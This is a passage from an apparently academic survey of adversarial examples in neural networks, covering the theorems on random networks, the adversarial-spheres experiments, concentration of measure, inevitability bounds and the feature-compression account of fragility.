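The 2021 theorem extended two earlier results. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Shacham had covered deep networks in which each layer is far narrower than the one before. They followed the gradient continuously instead of taking a single step, and found a sign change within roughly the same distance. They also noted that a result for every fixed input implies one for most inputs drawn from any source. Photographs are therefore no safer than random noise, so the shape of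 the data can't explain why these networks are fragile.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer and more hidden units than inputs, though not exponentially more. They also tested networks with one to six hidden layers, using 10,000 combinations of random network and random input at each setting. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a gradient step reversed the sign of the output every time. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but only with more inputs and units.

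That success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the search allowed steps up to 20 times the gradient's length. The gradient's length is around 1, so a step could be about 20 long, while an input with 50 values had a length of only about 7. Better evidence for the theory is that the average length of the required step stayed roughly constant as the number of input values $d$ grew, while the length of the inputs grew as $\sqrt{d}$.

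For one hidden ReLU layer, Bubeck and colleagues add that the same direction works for every input. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. Since max(0, *t*) = *t*/2 + |*t*|/2, part of the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights point in this direction. A step along the direction therefore shifts that sum by the same amount from any starting point. Bubeck and colleagues say they could prove that the direction works for every input, but they don't write out the proof. The attacker still has to choose between adding and subtracting the perturbation, so one fixed perturbation would reverse only outputs of one sign.

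Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Their proof covers almost any nonconstant, continuous activation function whose slope doesn't grow too fast. They show that the network is close to linear along the gradient, and they don't need it to be close to linear in every other direction. The result also holds in the infinite-width limit, so making a random network wider doesn't eventually make it robust.

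They describe an exception. Suppose each unit outputs max(0, *t* − 1), and the input is so short that no unit's sum reaches 1. Every unit then outputs zero for any such input, so the network is stable to small perturbations.

Image decoders usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small table of weights at every position in the image. Such a layer contains far fewer independent random numbers than a fully connected one, so the earlier proofs don't apply directly. Daniely and Mehalel split each layer's action into separate spatial frequencies and showed that a random layer amplifies none of them by more than a constant factor. They then proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of constant length reverses the sign. If most input values aren't close to zero, that length is again of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

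Their proof assumes a smooth activation function and a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much from one to the next. It covers smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself, for which they only conjecture the same result.

### How layers combine

The product of the layers' largest amplification factors, which gave Szegedy and colleagues their limit for AlexNet, is far too pessimistic for random networks.

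When a layer has as many outputs as inputs and random weights of variance 2/*N*, where *N* is the width, the weights double a signal's squared length on average and the ReLUs that follow halve it, leaving it unchanged. For large *N*, the weights stretch the most sensitive direction by about 2.8. Ten such layers could make a perturbation grow about 33,000 times, but only if each layer's output were the perturbation that the next layer amplifies most. Layers with independent random weights don't line up in this way.

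Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, worked out how much depth does add. For wide networks without biases, *L* hidden layers and one output, the largest Euclidean amplification factor over all inputs is, up to a constant,

$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}.$$

An earlier upper bound grew exponentially with depth. In the new formula, going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies the factor by only about 2.4. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ appears even with one hidden layer and reflects the scale chosen for the weights. With that scale, the output for a typical input is about as large as the input's length, so with a gradient of length $\sqrt{d}$ the output again changes sign at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

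This result also requires very wide layers. With 3,072 inputs and 10 hidden layers, the stated condition requires about 10 billion units per layer, multiplied by an unspecified constant. For networks with random biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows roughly as the square root of depth, but it is unclear whether the true factor grows that fast.

Depth can greatly increase the total amplification if the weights are larger. Multiplying all the weights in ten layers by 1.5 makes the amplification factor about 58 times as large. But in a ReLU network without biases, the output grows by the same factor, so the perturbation needed to reverse its sign stays the same. The larger amplification would matter for a decoder whose output is an image or a physical quantity, unless the rest of the system corrected for the change of scale.

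Extreme depth has the opposite effect. As two signals pass through a wide random ReLU layer, the angle between them shrinks. An angle of 90 degrees at the input becomes about 71 degrees after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. Bartlett and colleagues show that with at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width, the output is probably almost the same for all inputs of equal length. No perturbation then reverses its sign, but the network is useless as a decoder. When the input dimension $d$ is 3,072, $d^3$ is about 29 billion. Bartlett and colleagues don't know how sensitivity changes at depths between a fixed number of layers and this extreme.

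Montanari and Wu regard this example as special because the output has the same sign for every input. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and a network gives each sign to a substantial share of them, most inputs must lie close to a sign change, however deep the network is. But a single gradient step may not reach that change, because the output becomes a rougher function of the input as depth increases.

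### Growth with the number of inputs

As with logistic regression, the largest shift under a max-norm limit depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, not on its Euclidean length. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) showed that this sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$ in freshly initialised networks.

The reason is easiest to see in a single unit that receives all *d* inputs. Designers normally give its weights a variance proportional to 1/*d*, so that the strength of its output doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Each weight is then typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the absolute values of all *d* weights add up to about $\sqrt{d}$.

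In a deep network, each gradient entry is the sum, over all active paths from one input value to the output, of the product of the weights along the path. Wider layers create more paths, but the standard initialisation gives them smaller weights, and the two effects cancel. The gradient's Euclidean length therefore doesn't depend on the number of inputs, *d*, while each entry shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the sum of the entries' absolute values grows as $\sqrt{d}$. This holds for both fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Going from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplies the number of inputs by 64 and the sum by 8.

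Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to *d* because they held the typical weight constant. Tanay and Griffin's objection that the clean score grows just as fast doesn't apply to random weights, because the contributions to the clean output have random signs and largely cancel. So the more inputs an untrained network has, the less each one has to change to cause harm.

Starting with much smaller weights does not solve the problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the signal in a deep network would then fade before reaching the output, making training impossible. Shrinking the image by averaging neighbouring values, instead of skipping positions, does reduce the gradients.

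### After training

The estimate $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ depends on the gradient being unrelated to the input, and training can change that. If a trained ReLU network without biases had a cosine of 0.1 between gradient and input, the same linear estimate predicts that a perturbation 10% as long as the input would be needed to change the output's sign, whatever the dimension $d$. The theorems on random weights therefore show that a deep architecture alone doesn't make a decoder robust, but they don't establish whether training does. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are fragile for the same reason.

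Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the initial behaviour persists in trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images to up to 256 × 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels. They then trained convolutional networks on each size, all with the same number of weights. After ordinary training, the summed absolute gradient of the loss on test images still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Perturbations of at most 0.08% of the pixel range also changed more predicted labels on the larger images, although accuracy without perturbations was the same at every size.

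This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, whose linear classifier needed the same change per pixel after they enlarged its images. The difference may come from the training. Copied pixels never differ from one another in the training images, so ordinary training does little to remove a random network's sensitivity to such differences. A support vector machine would remove it because it penalises large weights. If this is right, a kind of tilt inherited from the initial weights persists after training in directions where the data don't vary.

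Adversarial training with projected gradient descent made vulnerability depend less on image size and, when strong enough, removed the dependence. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared. The networks could reach the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability at each image size, as if the images had first been shrunk back to 32 × 32 pixels.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested photographs with a true resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, sorted into 12 classes. Vulnerability again grew with the number of inputs. But adversarial training gave much better combinations of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on reduced versions, so extra inputs can help a robust decoder if they carry extra information.

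During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened with $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training examples, a network's gradients may return to something like their initial properties. Stopping the training early reduced vulnerability but gave up the last few points of accuracy.

Proofs for trained networks cover much narrower cases. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 result that trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer are fragile if they fit every training example and there are at most about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input values. For images with 150,528 values, the limit is about 388 training images.

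## Two concentric spheres and the geometry of rare errors

It is hard to prove how close a trained classifier's errors lie to natural photographs, because there is no formula for such photographs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*) introduced a task without this difficulty. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. An ideal decoder compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. It never makes a mistake, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer.

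### Errors that 20 million test points missed

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it got every one right.

A search using projected gradient descent still found errors. It rescaled the point to its original length after each step, so the point stayed on its own sphere and the correct answer never changed. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A perturbation of 0.18 is 18% of the input's length, which is large compared with the perturbations that fool image classifiers but well below the 0.3 gap between the spheres.

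With between 10 and 90 dimensions, the same search found no errors in the trained network, but with 100, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account can't explain these errors, at least in its original form. It requires directions in which the data hardly vary, so that the boundary can tilt along them with little effect on accuracy, but points on a sphere vary equally in every direction.

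### A nearly perfect decoder with the wrong weights

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their sums instead of applying a ReLU. After a suitable rotation of the input, its decision boundary has a simple formula:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1.$$

Here the $z_i$ are the rotated input values and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the weights. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If one $\alpha_i$ is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere with all its length in the corresponding direction gives a sum of 1.2, and the network wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere. But a random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and the wrong values cancel out.

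With 50 million training points, every $\alpha_i$ ended up in the correct range. With 1 million, at least 325 of the 500 were outside it, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at no more than about 1 in 100 billion.

They then started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The usual loss rewards greater confidence on typical points and gives almost no weight to errors too rare to appear in random samples. Training therefore caused this network's fragility, and enough data removed it.

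### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. In *n* dimensions each square therefore averages 1/*n*, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√*n*, or 0.045 when *n* is 500. Whichever direction we call north, a random point's height above or below the equator is one such coordinate, so in 500 dimensions about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

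If we extend the northern hemisphere to include every point within a distance of 0.1 of it, the enlarged region covers 55% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and almost 99% in 500 dimensions.

Much smaller regions behave similarly. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point almost exactly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√500, and 1% of that distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. A cap around the north pole with 1% of the surface therefore extends down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.104. Half the sphere lies within 0.104 of this cap, and 99% lies within 0.208.

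Among all regions that cover the same share of the sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it, according to a classical theorem called an isoperimetric inequality. If a decoder's errors cover 1% of the sphere in any other arrangement, such as thousands of scattered patches, at least as many points lie within that distance of an error as when the errors form a cap.

### The bound on the distance to an error

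Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a decoder gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ its share of the surface, which is the error rate, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For error rates up to one half, Gilmer and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$d(E) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $q$ of a normal distribution lies. In simulations with actual caps, the formula was accurate without any extra constant.

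With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance can be at most 2.33/√500, or about 0.104. At the same error rate in 50,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.0104. Better accuracy raises the limit slowly, and to double it in 500 dimensions, a decoder has to reduce its error rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 600,000. At 1 in 10 million, the limit is 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that the search measured for the ReLU network, whose exact error rate is unknown.

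The bound holds for any decoder. To see how close real decoders come to it, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, including squaring networks and ReLU networks with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights. In all of them, the measured distance was close to the largest possible for the error rate. The comparison covers only networks, or stages of training, with enough errors to be counted in a sample of a million points.

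Inputs made of *n* bits behave similarly. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes an earlier result showing that an attacker who can change on the order of √*n* bits can raise an error rate from 1% to 50%. For a 10,000-bit input, that is roughly 100 bits.

The theorem places no limit on a decoder without errors, so it does not make the spheres task inherently fragile. The length-measuring decoder makes no errors, and neither did the squaring network trained on 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust and nearly perfect classifier for the task from the distances between data points.

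### Why random noise misses the errors

If a random point moves a fixed distance along the sphere in a random direction, it ends up at another random point, which is no more likely to be an error than the first. Random movements of length 0.18 would therefore lead to errors in the ReLU network almost as rarely as no movement, even though a typical starting point is about that far from an error.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, analyse this contrast with a different model. Each of two classes fills a solid ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, and the centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface midway between them. Although the balls overlap when $\varepsilon$ is small, concentration keeps most points of each class close to the parallel surface through their own centre, at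 a distance of about $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. For evenly filled balls and a perturbation size $\delta$ larger than $\varepsilon$, Sutton and colleagues prove that

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{error without perturbation}) &\le \tfrac12\,(1-\varepsilon^2)^{n/2},\\
P(\text{no harmful perturbation up to length }\delta) &\le \tfrac12\,\big(1-(\delta-\varepsilon)^2\big)^{n/2},\\
P(\text{error after random perturbation up to length }\delta) &\le \Big(1-\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta}\big)^2\Big)^{n/2}.
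\end{aligned}$$

With 10,000 dimensions and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the classifier gets fewer than 2 in a million points wrong. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the answer for all but about 2 in a million points. Random perturbations of length up to 0.5 cause errors at most 0.4% of the time, because they typically move a point only about 0.005 towards or away from the boundary.

To test this on images, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplane versus cat, and trained a convolutional network for each. For each image, they looked for the shortest step along the gradient of the loss, up to a length of 5, that made the network misclassify it. If they found one, they then added 2,000 random perturbations to the image at several multiples of that length. In a 2024 version of the paper, they also tested pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and traffic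 signs (GTSRB), as well as two large networks already trained on ImageNet.

| Images | Input values | Fooled by gradient step | Fooled by random noise 5 times as long | Fooled by random noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
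| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

The last two columns cover only images on which the gradient step fooled the model, and noise counts as successful on an image if any of the random perturbations fooled the model. Noise was least effective on the images with by far the most input values, as the theory predicts.

Random noise was still much more effective than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues prove that noise up to ten times as large as the distance to a flat boundary crosses that boundary with probability at most $\tfrac12(1-1/100)^{n/2}$. For a CIFAR-10 image this is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 attempts should almost never produce a success, yet they did for 41% of the images. A single gradient step may miss the shortest route to an error, so the true boundaries were probably closer than the step lengths suggest. Curved boundaries could also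 help explain why the noise succeeded so often.

Random noise can miss the errors only if there is a margin between typical points and the boundary. Suppose the classes are the two halves of a ball, separated by a flat boundary. Noise drawn from a ball of the same size then changes the answer exactly a quarter of the time in any number of dimensions, because its component perpendicular to the boundary must be larger than the point's own and in the opposite direction. With a fixed margin, the probability instead falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A network can therefore pass extensive tests with random noise and still be fragile.

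The error rate on noisy images still limits how far a typical noisy image can be from the nearest error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes research that treats adversarial examples as a natural consequence of mistakes on noisy images. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 3,072 values, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Because of concentration of measure, at least half of the copies are then within 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, of an error, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. This argument doesn't require the images themselves to fill a sphere, because the noise spreads in every direction around each one.

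### Theorems of inevitability

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a stronger result that applies even to decoders without errors. Suppose a decoder assigns a class to at most half of a sphere. The other labels then cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to one of them. A random member of the class is either already misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

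$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $V$ is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere.

If one class fills the northern hemisphere and the other the southern, $V$ is 2. In 500 dimensions, more than 99.99% of points are then within 0.2 of a point with the other label, even for a perfect decoder. But a point that crosses the equator changes class, so the decoder's new answer is correct. Shafahi and colleagues count any such change of label as an adversarial example, whereas Gilmer and colleagues' search found actual misclassifications.

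For images with values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube instead of a sphere, the corresponding probability under a Euclidean limit is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. With $U$ = 2, more than 99.9% of the class is within distance 1 of a point with another label, even for images with 150,528 values and lengths of up to 388. Under a max-norm limit, the bound is usually too weak to be informative.

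The density is the weak point of the argument, because $U$ can be enormous. If a class fills only half the range of each input value, $U$ is $2^n$. The bound is then uninformative for perturbations smaller than about a third of the pixel range per value. Real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

Shafahi and colleagues extend Tanay and Griffin's finding about enlarged digits from linear classifiers to the best possible classifiers. They prove that if every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier becomes exactly $b$ times as long, so the change per pixel stays the same. Networks given ordinary training still became more fragile on the larger images, as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments. After adversarial training, doubling the image's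 width doubled the length of the perturbation needed, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more fragile, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of this to the photographs being more varied and less concentrated. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because objects in photographs are also harder to tell apart than digits. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

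Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from the observation that people recognise objects in slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers of natural images exist. They prove that whenever a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated in a tiny part of the region that the classifier assigns to it. For input vectors with 3,072 components and length at most 1, robustness to perturbations of size 0.1 requires nearly all of that class to occupy no more than about $10^{-133}$ of the region's volume. If the classes are also concentrated in well-separated places, a robust classifier must exist, although the proof doesn't show how to train one.

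In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point on a sphere, and its density rises so steeply towards that point that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's highest density is infinite, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information here. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can change the answer for only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second.

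### How concentrated are real images?

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a version of their bound could hold for MNIST. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and drew a flat boundary that cut off the 1% of digits furthest along that direction. If a classifier made all its errors beyond this boundary, the average distance from a random digit to the nearest error would be 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was just 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of about 5.0, though a better search might find closer errors. So having a few errors doesn't force the average distance down to 1.3, and training can increase it considerably.

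Estimates for photographs support the same conclusion. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches for the arrangement of errors that leaves the most CIFAR-10 images safe. With the best arrangement it found, a classifier would fail on only 6.3% of images under max-norm perturbations of up to 8/255. An earlier method, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), gave 18.1%. Both papers report that trained classifiers fail much more often than concentration requires. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) also finds a large gap, using networks that generate images resembling MNIST and ImageNet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples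 by itself.

These estimates may be too optimistic about what is achievable, since they allow errors to lie anywhere. The 6.3% classifier requires knowing every image's correct label and may be impossible to learn from examples. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that realistic limits must account for the labels. A trained classifier's mistakes are likely to fall on images whose labels are uncertain, and those may lie much closer to other images than errors placed as far away as possible.

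## Trained classifiers compared with optimal decoders and human perception

To tell how much of a decoder's fragility comes from its task, we need to know how large a perturbation the best possible decoder would tolerate. Nobody knows this for photographs, so *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) uses an artificial task for which it can be calculated. The paper concludes that a network's tolerance can be as low as $1/\sqrt d$ of the best possible, where $d$ is the input dimension.

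### One bit among many

Each input in this task carries *d* bits, $z_1$ to $z_d$, and each bit is +1 or −1. Gao and colleagues draw *d* random vectors, $a_1$ to $a_d$, with *d* normally distributed entries each, and add them up with the bits as signs:

$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_da_d.$$

The label is the last bit. The other bits are interference, and together they produce $2^d$ possible inputs, half of them in each class.

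The best decoder compares what it receives with all $2^d$ possible inputs and returns the last bit of the nearest one. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a positive constant $\alpha$, two inputs with different labels are very probably at least $\alpha\sqrt d$ apart. This decoder therefore tolerates any perturbation shorter than half that distance.

A two-bit example with $a_1$ = (10, 0) and $a_2$ = (4, 1) shows why a linear decoder does worse. The inputs (14, 1) and (−6, 1) have the label +1, while (6, −1) and (−14, −1) have the label −1. The first coordinate depends mostly on the interfering bit, so the most robust linear decoder uses only the sign of the second coordinate, and a perturbation slightly longer than 1 can reverse its output. The closest inputs with different labels are about 8.2 apart, so the nearest-input decoder tolerates perturbations of up to about 4.1.

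Gao and colleagues consider the case of *d* bits and a network without activation functions, whose layers reduce to a single weighted sum. They assume that the output equals the last bit exactly for every possible input. The output can't depend on the other bits, so the weights must be perpendicular to all of $a_1$ to $a_{d-1}$. In *d* dimensions, only one direction, $q$, is perpendicular to all of these. The network's output therefore depends on $a_d$ only through its component along $q$, which has length $r$. Since $a_d$ is random and independent of $q$, $r$ is the absolute value of a single normally distributed number, typically about 0.7 whatever *d* is. A perturbation slightly longer than $r$ along $q$ changes the answer.

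With 3,072 inputs, $a_d$ has a length of about 55, and the linear network uses only about 0.7 of it. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. The nearest-input decoder can use the full length because it decodes the other bits at the same time and can in effect subtract them.

An input in this task has length about *d*, so the harmful perturbation is about 1/*d* of that length. The theorems on networks with random weights gave a ratio of about $1/\sqrt d$.

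However, the best decoder may be impractical to run. Comparing an input with all $2^d$ candidates is impossible for 3,072 bits, and nobody knows a fast exact method for the general problem. Some of the gap could therefore exist for any decoder that is feasible to run, not just for neural networks.

### Does "root cause" follow?

Gao and colleagues also prove a simpler theorem, in which each of *d* classes contains one random point. The nearest-point decoder tolerates perturbations of up to about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39 for 3,072 inputs, while a perturbation of constant length can fool their network. But the nearest-point decoder is itself a very simple network. Finding the nearest point $x_i$ is the same as finding the highest of the scores

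$$x_i\cdot x - \tfrac12\|x_i\|^2,$$

and each score is a weighted sum plus a constant. A single linear layer therefore achieves the best possible robustness. The gap in the theorem comes from requiring a score of exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. A classifier only needs the correct score to be the highest.

In the task with $2^d$ inputs, relaxing this requirement doesn't necessarily help. A linear decoder's boundary is flat, so if it separates two classes of inputs, it also separates any weighted average of one class from any weighted average of the other. In the two-bit example, (0, 1) is a weighted average of the two inputs labelled +1, and (0, −1) is a weighted average of the two labelled −1. These points are 2 apart, so no flat boundary can stay more than 1 away from all four inputs. This limit comes from the boundary being flat, which isn't required in a network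 with ReLUs.

The proof for nonlinear networks covers only small neighbourhoods. It compares the direction from one class to the other with the gradients of the class scores. If these directions are all random and independent, a perturbation about $1/\sqrt d$ as long as the difference between the classes can imitate the change of class. But the proof doesn't explain why a trained network's gradients would be independent of the class difference.

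A more general argument has the same difficulty. On the straight path from an input to the nearest input of another class, the score changes at a rate equal to the gradient's length times $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the path. An attacker who follows the gradient gets the full rate. If the gradient's length is roughly constant, then

$$\frac{\text{length of the attack}}{\text{length of the straight path}} \approx \text{average of }\cos\theta.$$

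This holds for any smooth decoder, including ones that aren't neural networks. It describes fragility precisely but doesn't explain why training produces gradients at such large angles to the class difference. One explanation is overfitting, as in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier with its 87-degree tilt, and another is sensitivity left over from the initial weights. Feature compression looks more like a common consequence of several causes than the root of them all. Gao and colleagues gave a two-page version from 2026 the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

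### Trained networks on the same task

Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 12 inputs and 3,000 hidden units on the task with $2^d$ inputs, after enlarging every interfering vector fivefold. In nine of ten networks that classified all the training inputs correctly, the measured ratio of the network's tolerance to the length of $a_{12}$ was within about 0.04 of the theory's prediction. The predictions ranged from 0.15 to 0.59.

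In the tenth network, the predicted cosine was 0.07 and the measured cosine was 0.78. Its weights were almost perpendicular to the direction the theorem requires, yet it also classified every training input correctly. Training had given its scores the right signs but not the exact values the theorem assumes.

Fifty networks with a hidden ReLU layer had an average ratio of about 0.33, and deeper networks had similarly small ratios. With 17 inputs, gradient searches found harmful perturbations about 0.15 times as long as $a_{17}$. So nonlinear networks can also be fragile on this task. But the 17-input results come from a single set of random vectors, and the inputs are too short to establish how the gap grows with *d*.

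For digits, Gao and colleagues used human judgement in place of the optimal decoder. They erased part of the upper stroke in five images of a 7 until their network classified each one as a 1, and took half the length of that change as the amount a person would tolerate. Adversarial perturbations were 25% to 82% of this length, so on some images the network was nearly as robust as the human standard. In four of the five cases, the cosine at the original image was less than half the measured ratio. A prediction that followed the gradient along the whole path was closer to the measured ratio.

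The ImageNet test paired four photographs of English springers with the nearest available photographs of Afghan hounds. Perturbations with a length of about 5.8, or 6% to 8% of half the distance between the paired images, made the network classify the springers as Afghan hounds. This is weaker evidence about the best possible decoder, because photographs of different dogs also differ in background, pose and light, so half the distance between them isn't necessarily the smallest change that would confuse a person.

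Some researchers link fragility to compression inside the network. Stevinson (2025) argues in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that fragility can be a by-product of fitting many features into a compressed internal representation. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues show in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that some kinds of compressibility can create a few highly sensitive directions. Both effects might produce large angles between gradients and class differences, but neither paper identifies compression as the only cause.

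### The images a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues compare networks with human perception instead of a calculated optimum. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For "cat", these could include noise that no person would call a cat.

To sample the set, they start from an image whose values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient that increases the probability of "cat", resetting any value that leaves this range to the nearest limit, and stop once the probability exceeds 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times from new starting images.

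They measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_d$ are the variances of the samples along their *d* principal directions, it is

$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and *d* if it is equal in all *d* directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, but this estimate is too low unless the number of samples is enormous.

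An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs in one class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

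### Does the starting noise inflate the dimension?

The starting noise has equal variance in all 3,072 directions. A million such images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 before any search, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The network's value of about 3,060 is almost the same. If the search moves each image only slightly, the samples keep nearly all of the noise's spread, whatever the shape of the rest of the set.

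Starting from photographs should give a much lower participation ratio. Tiny changes are enough to make an ordinary network classify a photograph of a truck as a cat, so the resulting samples would spread much like photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did start some searches from photographs, but they compared only the distances travelled, which were slightly shorter than from noise. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat, but it isn't an independent measurement of the set's size that could explain why the network is fragile.

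CLIP, a network that matches images to text, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 for several descriptions of scenes. Its ratio for a string of random letters was statistically indistinguishable from these. Salvatore and colleagues interpret this as severe misalignment, but we would also expect it if the starting noise largely determines the measurement.

In the strict mathematical sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. A network's output changes continuously, so if it gives an image a probability of 0.91, the probability stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The set of images that people would call cats also has full dimension, because people still see a cat after faint noise is added. Real photographs of cats are only a small part of that set, so it isn't quite fair to compare them with everything a network calls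 a cat.

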